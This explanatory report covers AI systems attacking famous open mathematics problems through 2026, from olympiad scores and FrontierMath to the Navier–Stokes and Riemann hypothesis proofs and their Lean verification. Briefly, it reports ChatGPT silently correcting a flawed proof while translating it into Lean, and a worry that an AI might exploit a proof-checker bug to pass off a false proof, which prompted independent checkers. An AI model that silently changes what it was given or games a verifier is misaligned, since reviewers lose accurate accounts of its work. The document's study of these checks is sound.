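# Predictions and results on AI solving famous open problems in mathematics

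## The question, the basic terms and AI's record up to the end of 2025

AI first solved famous open problems in mathematics in 2026. People still disagree about how much those solutions add to mathematics and how far the AI systems depended on human experts.

An open problem is a precisely stated mathematical question that nobody has yet settled. The Millennium Prize Problems, among the best known, are seven problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute named in 2000 with a prize of $1 million for each. The Erdős problems are more than a thousand questions that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed, and a public website lists them with their known status. They are a much more mixed collection, ranging from celebrated problems to ones that hardly anyone has read. Most AI systems now working on such questions are language models, which learn from text and can write mathematical arguments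 in ordinary language or in code. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) recounts that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all reported advances in mathematics by September 2026.

People have said that "AI solved a math problem" about four different kinds of achievement, and the debate often confused them. Examiners already know the answer to a contest problem, which they chose because a very talented teenager can solve it in an hour or two. Retrieval means finding a published solution that the people interested in the problem had forgotten or never seen. A small new result settles an open question that few people had worked on and that little else depends on. A famous open problem is one that many specialists have tried and failed to solve over decades. Nearly all of AI's record up to the end of 2025 consists of contest problems and retrieval.

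### How a computer checks a proof

Mathematicians usually write proofs in ordinary language for other people to read. A language model can produce a proof of this kind that looks right but has a gap in its reasoning. Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, reported in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* that the chatbots she questioned tended to be right on standard topics and subtly wrong at the cutting edge. A formal proof avoids this problem because its author writes it in a programming language such as Lean, and a computer then checks every step.

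Take the statement that the sum of two even numbers is even. In Lean it can look like this:

```
theorem sum_of_evens (m n : ℕ) (hm : Even m) (hn : Even n) :
    Even (m + n) := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨a + b, by omega⟩
```

The first two lines state the theorem: m and n are natural numbers, `hm` and `hn` are the assumptions that each of them is even, and `Even (m + n)` is the claim. The rest is the proof. It uses Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems that Lean's users have written and checked, which defines an even number as one of the form r + r. The two `obtain` lines apply that definition to the assumptions to get numbers a and b with m = a + a and n = b + b. The last line gives a + b as the number whose double is m + n, and uses `omega`, a routine for simple equations between whole numbers, to do the remaining arithmetic. If somebody changed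 a + b to a + b + 1, Lean would report an error.

Lean turns all this into elementary logical steps, which a small program called the kernel checks. If the kernel accepts a proof, the proof establishes the statement as written, but that statement may not be the one mathematicians had in mind. This can be a real worry for research problems. Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, had to deal with it in *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a set of open problems for AI to settle in Lean. A separate checker compares each submission with a trusted copy of the statement and accepts only a proof or disproof of exactly that statement. Where software had translated a problem into Lean, the mathematician Thomas Bloom read the translation to confirm that it matched the original.

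### The 2024 Olympiad: learning from Lean's checker

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest of six problems for secondary-school students, who work in two sessions of four and a half hours each. Each problem is worth seven points, for a maximum of 42. In July 2024 Google DeepMind tested two systems on that year's problems, using AlphaProof for algebra, number theory and combinatorics, and AlphaGeometry 2 for geometry.

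AlphaProof learned by trial and error, with Lean checking its proofs. Mathematicians have written far less in Lean than in ordinary language, so Google DeepMind first had to create practice problems. According to the company's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), a version of its Gemini model translated about a million problems into Lean. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that this produced 80 million formal statements. A bad translation does little harm, since AlphaProof can still practise by trying to prove or refute the garbled statement.

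AlphaProof then worked through the statements. Its language model proposes a step, Lean accepts or rejects it, and the search continues from what remains to be proved. Most attempts fail. When one produces a complete proof that Lean accepts, training makes the model more likely to propose similar steps, and the improved model can prove somewhat harder statements. The method comes from AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, but uses the result of Lean's check in place of a win or a loss. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) later gave the details in *Nature*.

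For the contest, when AlphaProof could not solve a problem, it also generated variations of that problem and trained on them until it found a full solution. People do roughly the same when they try an easier version first, but no person could work through as many variations.

AlphaGeometry 2 pairs a language model with a symbolic engine that derives consequences from a diagram. The hard part of an olympiad geometry problem is often adding a point or line that the question doesn't mention, after which the deductions become routine. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* reports a success rate of 84% on 25 years of IMO geometry problems, compared with 54% for the previous version. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the 2024 IMO geometry problem within 19 seconds of receiving it in formal language.

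Together the systems solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points, one short of gold. AlphaProof solved the hardest problem of the year, which only five contestants had solved, but neither of the two combinatorics problems. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, marked the solutions with Joseph Myers, the chair of the committee that had selected the problems. Gowers called one construction "well beyond what I thought was state of the art."

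The conditions were much easier than those a student faces. People translated the problems into formal language by hand, and while one solution took minutes, others took up to three days of computing. The result showed that a machine could find difficult proofs that were certainly correct, provided that people translated the problems first and the machine had enough time.

### The 2025 Olympiad: gold scores in ordinary language

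A year later, neither condition applied. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported scoring 35 points out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold. The AI researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky had made rival forecasts about AI reaching gold. Both companies used language models that read the official problems and wrote proofs in ordinary language within the students' time limit. Scientific American reported that OpenAI's experimental model had no internet access or mathematical software.

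Both systems solved Problems 1 to 5 and failed on Problem 6, which asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles needed to cover a 2025 × 2025 grid except for exactly one square in every row and every column. The answer is 2112, though a natural first guess is 4048, and a solution must also prove that no smaller number works. According to *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?*, only six of the 630 contestants earned full marks on the problem.

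The two companies had their proofs marked differently. OpenAI recruited three former IMO medalists, who all had to agree on each score, and posted the proofs online. Google sent its proofs to IMO coordinators, who also mark the students' papers. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, described this as official grading and certification, and quoted the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirming the score. They also noted that the IMO had confirmed only the answers, not the system or the process behind them.

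In *IMO 2025* (2025), a grader at the contest called the word "official" a misrepresentation at best, because consulting a few individual coordinators is very different from submitting work through channels that all the IMO's officials have endorsed. The grader wanted an arbiter outside the companies to set the test conditions and publish them.

Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, and an IMO gold medalist, made the more general argument on the social network Mastodon. He said that a student team that would usually miss bronze might reach gold if it had several days for each question, if its leader rewrote the questions to make them easier to work with, if its six members could confer and submit only their best answer, or if it could withdraw unnoticed when it got nowhere. Tao concluded that people should not read much into comparisons between AI systems,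 or between an AI system and a human medalist, unless someone other than the competitors sets the method in advance.

Some of these objections applied to Google's approach. Its model explored many lines of attack in parallel and combined them, and its instructions included general hints on IMO problems and a collection of good solutions to earlier ones. Riehl made the same complaint about systems that generate several answers and submit the one they rate highest. The critics were right that an AI's score of 35 is not directly comparable to a student's 35, though none of their objections implies that the proofs were wrong.

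A separate reason for caution was that the problems happened to leave a wide gap in difficulty. Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, rates IMO problems for difficulty on a scale that runs up to about 50. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the five problems the models solved had ratings between 5 and 25, while Problem 6 was rated 50. Google's Deep Think had already solved a problem rated 30 that spring, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 in 2024. With no problem rated between 25 and 50, the contest could not show how far the new models could go. Epoch AI was still impressed by the models' reliability. With one submission each, they produced five proofs without a logical gap, in a format that no computer could check for them.

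Mathematical research differs from contests. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, recalled that when he arrived at Cambridge with an IMO gold medal, he could not have helped any of the research mathematicians there.

### FrontierMath: research-level questions with known answers

Epoch AI had already tried to build a test closer to research. FrontierMath, introduced in November 2024, is a collection of unpublished problems from more than 70 mathematicians, by the count in *Thinking Machines* (2025). A typical problem would take a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest would take days. The original set had 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3. Epoch later added Tier 4, which has 50 problems that professors and postdocs devised as short research projects.

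Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* explains that a model may reason at length and run Python code, but must then submit a short program that returns the answer, usually a number or an algebraic expression. A right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing. The setters try to choose answers that are very hard to guess, but nobody reads a proof. However difficult the questions are, they are like contest problems in that their setters already know the answers.

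When the benchmark launched, models such as GPT-4 and Gemini scored below 2%. Weeks later, in December 2024, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had scored a little over 25%. It then emerged that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. Fortune (2025) reported that an Epoch contractor had complained on the forum LessWrong that contributing mathematicians did not know about the connection. Fortune also reported that Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologized.

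In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch AI said that OpenAI had commissioned the 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI could see the questions and solutions, except for a set of 50 then in preparation, for which it would get only the questions. The contract barred Epoch from naming OpenAI publicly without its permission, which OpenAI gave only shortly before the o3 announcement. But Epoch conceded that the contract had not stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor, and that it should have done so more systematically. OpenAI had promised verbally not to train on the problems. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said he believed OpenAI's score but that Epoch could not vouch for it without running its own test, The Decoder reported.

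When Epoch ran its own test in April 2025, o3 scored about 10%, according to TechRepublic's *Did OpenAI Win Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad?*. OpenAI's higher score has possible innocent explanations. The company may have given the model more computing time or better supporting software, and it used an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch used 290.

Later results are better evidence on whether access to the problems helped. In Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 Tier 4 problems that OpenAI could see and 10 of the 20 that it could not. If OpenAI had been training on the answers, one would expect the model to do better on the problems the company could see. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that the next model to hold the Tier 4 record also did better on the unseen Tier 4 problems, though it did slightly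 better on the visible problems in the easier tiers. The secrecy was a real failing toward the contributors, but there is little sign in these figures that OpenAI's access inflated the scores.

Scores rose quickly. In September 2025 the best result on the main set was still GPT-5's 24.83%, according to *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026). On Tier 4, where Epoch had said some problems might resist AI for decades, GPT-5.2 Pro reached 31% and GPT-5.4 Pro 38%. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) then reported 48% for a Google system in a blind test. Epoch's staff typed in the problems themselves, but Google set no limit on how much computing the system could use.

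In June 2026 Epoch AI found errors in the benchmark. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes an update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems and left 338 in the whole collection, so older and newer scores are not directly comparable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a September 2026 score of 97.6% for that model on the corrected Tier 4, which corresponds to 40 of the 41 private problems. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87.8%, and its developer, Anthropic, had no access to the problems.

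With Tier 4 nearly solved, Epoch turned to questions whose answers nobody knew. For FrontierMath Erdős, Bloom picked 68 of the hardest and most interesting Erdős problems still open in August 2026. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra settled 3% of them on a budget of $300 per problem. The same model scored 97.6% on Tier 4. The two tests differ in several ways, including the Erdős test's requirement of a complete Lean proof, but the gap is still a good reason not to treat a benchmark score as a forecast of research results.

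### The October 2025 Erdős claims

The Erdős problems had already embarrassed OpenAI a year earlier, when its staff mistook solutions found in the literature for new ones, or at least described them that way. The first post, on October 12, 2025, was accurate. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025), Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI wrote that GPT-5 Pro was superhuman at searching the literature and had "solved" Erdős problem 339 by realizing that somebody else had solved it 20 years before.

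The mathematician Mark Sellke followed with a longer list of ten problems that the Erdős website marked as open, and partial progress on eleven more. Then Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and said that all of them had been open for decades. On a quick reading, "found solutions" could be taken to mean that the model had solved the problems itself.

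Bloom, who runs the website, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation." His site listed 1,103 problems at the time, by Sherwood News' count, and he keeps track of their status himself. He explained that he marks a problem as open when he personally knows of no paper that solves it. GPT-5 had found papers he had missed. Weil deleted his post, and the OpenAI researchers admitted the mistake. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing.

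The model had found papers that had escaped Bloom, who knows this collection as well as anyone. The reaction then undersold this, with Olson (2025) writing in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* that the model had simply scraped answers off the internet and regurgitated them. The Decoder noted that literature searches like this are most valuable where the relevant work is scattered or where authors use different words for the same thing, which is where keyword searches fail. Tao, too, thought AI's most immediate use in mathematics was tedious work of this sort, and saw only isolated examples of progress on hard questions.

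Small new results followed. By April 2026, *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) had reported that two AI systems, Harmonic's Aristotle and AxiomProver, had each written solutions to open Erdős problems in Lean. Most such problems were minor. When Bloom chose his 68 problems that August, he included only those whose solution by a human would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. He estimated that AI had until then solved between three and five Erdős problems of that caliber.

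## The famous problems solved in 2026

### The unit distance conjecture, May

In 1946 Erdős asked for the largest possible number, u(n), of pairs of points exactly one unit apart among n points in the plane. Nine points in a 3-by-3 grid with unit spacing have 12 such pairs, two in each row and two in each column, but another arrangement of nine points has 18. Erdős offered $300 for an answer and later $500, according to *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (Johnson, 2026).

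A large square grid gives about 2n pairs at distance 1, but it does better at other distances. A typical grid point has only four others at distance 1 and twelve at distance 5, because 3² + 4² = 5², so three steps one way and four the other reach as far as five steps straight ahead. Shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size turns all of these into unit distances. By choosing better distances for larger grids, Erdős got n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant. The extra exponent, C/log log n, falls toward zero as n grows. He conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better:

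```
u(n) ≤ n^(1 + o(1))
```

Here o(1) stands for any quantity that tends to zero as n grows. On May 20, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, the model's construction has at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, then showed that δ can be 0.014. Any fixed δ, however small, eventually exceeds a quantity that tends to zero, though with 0.014 that takes an astronomically large number of points.

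The construction starts from the same idea as Erdős's. His grid points correspond to the Gaussian integers, which are numbers a + bi where a and b are integers and i is the square root of −1. In this system 5 is not prime, because it equals (2 + i)(2 − i), and recombining such factors produces many grid points at the same distance from a given point. The model replaced the Gaussian integers with larger number systems that have more symmetries and so yield many more unit distances. To show that suitable systems exist, it used infinite class field towers, which are infinite sequences of larger and larger number systems. Algebraic number theorists knew these tools well but had not expected them to matter for points in the plane.

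OpenAI's staff had given a collection of Erdős problems to a general-purpose model not trained specifically for mathematics. Sébastien Bubeck told Johnson that the model found the solution without human input. Outside mathematicians then checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining it. Noga Alon of Princeton said that every mathematician working in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* set it apart from Erdős's thousands of other questions as both simple to explain and mathematically deep.

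### Navier–Stokes, September

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids, and people use them to design aircraft and forecast the weather. The Millennium Prize question is whether the equations can break down for a fluid that starts out moving smoothly. A simpler equation shows what this means. If a quantity starts at 1 and always grows at a rate equal to its own square, its value at time t is 1/(1 − t). It reaches 2 at t = 0.5 and 100 at t = 0.99, and has no finite value at t = 1. Mathematicians call this blow-up in finite time. In a fluid, the speed at some point would have to grow without limit despite viscosity, the internal friction that tends to smooth out motion.

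An outside force, such as gravity or a propeller, can also push the fluid. A violent enough force could cause a breakdown by itself, so the prize problem requires the force to be smooth. The official description lists four statements, and proving any one of them settles the problem. In statements A and B, a fluid without an outside force always stays smooth. In C and D, some smooth starting motion and smooth force lead to a breakdown.

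Two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had developed the main approach. Tao describes it in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium* (2026) using an abstract equation N(u) = f, where u is the fluid's motion and f the force. The method starts with a smooth solution u and adds a correction v that varies over much shorter distances. It chooses v so that N(u + v) is almost the same as N(u), which means the motion changes a lot while the force barely changes. Repeating this with ever finer corrections can give a motion that blows up in the limit. By 2023 the pair had made this work for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, but the small changes to the force added up to a change that was not smooth.

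Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, took up this approach with the help of language models. Scientific American reported that they worked on it for about a year before proving, on August 15, that the Euler equations can blow up under a smooth force. They had a proof checked in Lean by August 22, but Buckmaster called the first AI-written version "the most horrendous I have ever read," and they began rewriting it.

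On September 1, OpenAI's researchers heard a rumor that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) recounts that the company then set a new internal model to work on all the open Millennium problems and some easier ones. OpenAI ran many copies of the model as agents that could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and message each other. Nearly 100 agents solved the Euler problem for a fluid with no outside force acting on it in about 50 hours. OpenAI's staff then moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution.

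The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents running at once. It proved statements C and D on September 5, about 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check the proof in Lean. In the solution, a fluid that starts at rest develops a vortex that spirals inward, stretches and speeds up, while the fluid's total energy stays finite and the force on it stays smooth.

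People played a larger part than in the unit distance proof, though they did not have to supply the mathematical argument. They told separate groups of agents which of the four statements to aim for, decided where to concentrate computing power, and used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect each group's best ideas and pass them to the others. The agents working on Navier–Stokes wrote about 130 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, out of about 300 billion across all the problems. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, calculated that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, which makes the Navier–Stokes share about $6.5 million. Bubeck put the actual computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

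#### The dispute over credit

Buckmaster and Alpöge announced their results just before midnight on September 7, about 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement. Buckmaster said they had to publish early because word of their progress had reached OpenAI, and he apologized that one of their three papers was "AI slop." Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that he alleged OpenAI had learned of their progress and adopted the same method. Quanta Magazine interpreted his statement as also suggesting that OpenAI's researchers or agents might have gained access to work he and Alpöge had done using OpenAI's models.

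OpenAI denied this, saying that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen any of the pair's work before it became public, and that nobody had looked at user data to solve the problem. Bubeck said that OpenAI's Euler proof used a totally different method from the pair's, but accepted that its Navier–Stokes proof used a similar one. OpenAI acknowledged that the pair came first on the Euler equations with an outside force, and said that it had offered a joint announcement.

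The similar method is weak evidence of copying, because Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already published its main ideas and OpenAI's agents could read the literature. Despite its denial, OpenAI said it could not rule out that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) described the larger issue as whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools on unpublished discoveries. Both sides relied heavily on the work of the two mathematicians in Madrid, and Buckmaster said that Martínez-Zoroa deserved a Fields Medal.

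#### Two proofs that do not match

OpenAI published a proof in ordinary language alongside the Lean version. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found that the two do not correspond. One lemma in the written proof controls the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest theorem in Lean needs m + 5, so it is a weaker result. Elsewhere, the two versions give different bounds on an effect of the fluid's pressure and reach them by different arguments.

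In a small example, Bastounis and colleagues asked ChatGPT to translate into Lean a proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof they supplied was wrong because it factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². ChatGPT used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and produced a proof that Lean accepted. The statement was true and the Lean proof was valid, but the original proof was still wrong.

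OpenAI's theorem stands because Lean checked a complete proof of it. Bastounis and colleagues argue that experts need to review the written proof like any other paper, because the Lean check does not cover it. They do not claim that the written proof is wrong.

#### Blow-up without an outside force

OpenAI's result relied on a force pushing the fluid. In November Alpöge and Buckmaster posted a proof, again with heavy use of AI, that the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up with no such force. This is a stronger result because the fluid's own motion is enough to cause the breakdown. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) explains that the pair first used a computer to build an approximate solution that repeats its shape at ever smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution lies near it. The proof also has a Lean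 version. Tao found the general strategy clear but thought the paper still needed work before it would count as a properly written proof. He found the matching result for the Euler equations, which the pair wrote with Matei Coiculescu, easier to follow.

### OpenAI's October release

The Navier–Stokes effort was enormous, but when OpenAI released hundreds of results a month later, on October 6, it said that most had come from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, put the average at about three hours of computing per result, at a cost of very roughly $100 to $1,000.

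Published counts of the release differ partly because some count papers and others count results. OpenAI released 722 papers, which it sorted into 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The company's headline number was 372, which it described as results that either resolve open problems or make substantial progress on them, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). Quanta Magazine later gave the number of results as 377, according to Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026).

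Leech and colleagues reported that OpenAI claimed full solutions for 63% of the 372, or about 234, and special cases for another 27%. OpenAI had tried about 4,000 problems, so it claimed full solutions for roughly 6% of them. That is a low success rate, but a very large number of solved problems for a few hours of computing each. It is harder to judge how independently the model worked, because OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the proofs.

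The most famous result in the release was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, from theoretical computer science. Imagine a network in which every point must get one of k colors, and every link has a rule by which the color at one end determines the color at the other. If some coloring obeys all the rules, a computer can find it easily by choosing a color for one point and following the links. The conjecture says that when no coloring does, and k is large enough, it is NP-hard to tell whether some coloring obeys almost all the rules or every coloring breaks almost all of them. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. The conjecture implies that for many practical optimization problems, even slightly beating the best known approximations is NP-hard too. OpenAI supplied a Lean version of the proof. Three computer scientists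 who had heard rumors of the proof rushed out a milestone result of their own, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026).

Another result, L = BPL, concerns computers with very little memory, an amount that grows only with the logarithm of the size of the input. L is the class of yes-or-no problems that such a computer can solve, and BPL is the class it can solve with high probability if it can also toss coins. The proof shows that the two classes are the same, so tossing coins doesn't let such a computer solve any more problems.

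The quality of the checking varied widely across the release. Leech and colleagues counted complete Lean proofs for 42% of the results. They also counted three withdrawn proofs and 14 others that needed repairs, which they considered normal for research mathematics. Kevin Buzzard examined the Lean files more closely in a post on his Xena blog, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Of 290 theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, and Buzzard had no reason to expect the remaining files to fail. But the presence of Lean code did not mean that a paper's main theorem had been checked in Lean, and as of mid-November nobody had gone through the files systematically.

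### The Riemann hypothesis, November

The Riemann zeta function is the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + … for complex numbers s whose real part is greater than 1. It extends in a standard way to every other value of s except 1. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part 1/2.

*A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that the hypothesis gives the best possible bound on how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value. For example, there are 78,498 primes below a million, and the standard estimate is about 130 too high. The hypothesis implies that this error never grows much faster than the square root of the size, which for a million is 1,000. The generalized Riemann hypothesis extends the claim about the zeros of the zeta function to Dirichlet L-functions,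 which are used to study primes in patterns such as those ending in 7.

#### How Alpöge and Claude found the proof

On November 20 Alpöge released a proof of both hypotheses that he had found with Claude, Anthropic's model. The proof derives from an argument that Sergei Stepanov used for a related problem, with polynomials in place of whole numbers. A polynomial of degree d has at most d roots, counting repeats. If it has N different roots and each repeats m times, then N is at most d/m, so the more the roots repeat, the fewer different roots there can be. Derivatives make repeated roots easy to detect, but whole numbers have no obvious derivative.

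Alpöge and Claude found a substitute for the missing repetition in theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift in a chain imitates some of that repetition. For a sum over primes and their powers up to X, Claude proposed a chain of length √X, which Alpöge thought would astonish other mathematicians.

Alpöge had worked with Claude for months. According to the timeline he published, which Claude compiled from their work, they took the first step toward this proof on October 6, when they had a version of Stepanov's argument without the repetition. By about October 19 they were using a new identity that brought in the symmetric functions they needed. On October 20 they settled on a sum that gives weight to primes and their powers. By his account, they completed the proof late on a Sunday night, and he messaged Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about announcing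 it.

He said he chose the direction and guided Claude to the right setting, after which it far outpaced him. He also said he had little mastery of some of the mathematics in the final argument. In coverage that Torres summarized, Quanta Magazine noted that this was very different from October's single prompts. An expert who had prepared for this problem since his student days steered the work, though he could not have produced the whole proof himself.

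A written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, which Alpöge considered unfit to publish, so he released only the Lean code, about 17 million lines. Torres also recounts that on the same day the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page proof of the same hypothesis, written by hand, and that readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours.

#### Buzzard's four questions

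Eight days earlier, Buzzard had set out four questions to ask before believing that a Lean proof establishes a theorem. The Lean and Mathlib communities answered all four for the Riemann hypothesis within a day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

A Lean statement may not match the one mathematicians mean. Buzzard gave a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Checking a statement can take a lot of work. When the company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the statement depended on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had met nobody who had checked all the important ones. The Riemann hypothesis was much easier to check because its statement was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.

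Code compiles if Lean can process all of it without errors, but this can be difficult when the code is very long. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and he declined to vouch for the proof until the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code, and all got the same exported proof.

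A library of 17 million lines could contain a theorem with the right name but subtly altered definitions. To rule this out, the community wrote a separate file containing Mathlib's statement and nothing from Alpöge's library. Two independent tools then confirmed that his theorem matched that statement exactly.

*Does the proof exploit a bug in Lean?* In August 2026 Lean's developers dealt with bugs in its proof-checking kernel. Some people worried that an AI system might find such a bug and use it to pass off a false proof. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) wrote that he had never seen an AI agent try this without being asked. He still built a new checker, con-leche. Claude wrote the code and a proof that the checker cannot accept a contradiction. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), that guarantee assumes that standard set theory is consistent, and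 a bug in the software that runs con-leche could still cause trouble. Breitner therefore made a second version, con-ron, in another programming language, where the same bug is very unlikely.

Both accepted the Riemann proof, as did Lean's official kernel and several checkers that other people had written. Claude had helped write both the proof and con-leche, but a reader who distrusts con-leche for that reason can rely on the other checkers.

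#### Which hypothesis the checks covered

The community certified only the original Riemann hypothesis, as stated in Mathlib. Evidence for the generalized version comes from a separate check by Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) examined five theorems that together cover the original hypothesis and the generalized one for Dirichlet L-functions. He explained why the Lean statements express those hypotheses, compiled all 175,187 files, and checked the proof with both Lean's kernel and an independently written one. On November 21 he reported no errors.

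The generalized hypothesis therefore also has a complete Lean proof, though its statement did not go through the same community certification. Alpöge expects the method to work for the extended Riemann hypothesis, which covers an even wider family of functions, but his release did not include a proof.

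## Whether these solutions are major contributions to mathematics

Many mathematicians doubt that their field has gained much from the main results of 2026, though few question whether the results are correct. The most common reason for doubting their value is that people cannot yet learn from the proofs.

### Proofs that people do not understand

Mathematicians argued about unreadable proofs long before language models existed. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken at the University of Illinois proved the four color theorem, which states that four colors are enough to color any flat map so that neighboring regions look different. They showed that the smallest map needing five colors, if one existed, would have to contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions. For each arrangement, a computer confirmed that a four-coloring of some smaller map would lead to a four-coloring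 of the whole map, so no map needs five colors. Asterisk's *Automating Math* reports that the computer's work took more than a thousand hours, far too much for anyone to repeat by hand.

Acceptance of the computer proof of the four color theorem grew as other people redid the work. In 1997 Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas published a simpler proof that used 633 arrangements and still needed a computer. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof in Coq, a system similar to Lean.

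The Kepler conjecture, which says that equal balls can't be packed more densely than grocers stack oranges, was harder to settle. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998 that relied on huge computer calculations. Twelve referees worked on it for years, then reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not check all the calculations. The *Annals of Mathematics* published it anyway in 2005. Hales had meanwhile begun to formalize the whole proof, and his team finished in 2014. The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede point out in *After Math* (2026) that one aim of the formalization was to confirm that an argument people could follow but not easily check was a genuine proof.

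In both cases the mathematicians understood their own strategy and left the calculations to a computer. The precedents are therefore good evidence that mathematicians will come to trust proofs that are too long to read, but weaker evidence that they will value proofs whose ideas did not come from a person.

De Toffoli and Duede distinguish logical proofs, which a machine can check without understanding them, from intelligible proofs, which contain ideas that people can grasp, share and use to prove other things. Until recently, nobody could write a long logical proof without first having the ideas. On September 12 they accepted that OpenAI's Lean proof had made the Navier–Stokes result certain, but called it an answer and not yet a solution. They think an inspiring argument with gaps is just as serious a failing, because it can block a field when nobody knows whether to build on it. After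 the November announcement, they added in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that readers can in principle check a proof for themselves without trusting anyone, but practically every reader has to trust software to check seventeen million lines of Lean.

Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, gave a more practical reason for caring about understanding. Cohn thinks mathematicians cannot just give other people the answers they need without the explanations, because people who lack the relevant understanding cannot figure out what they need to know.

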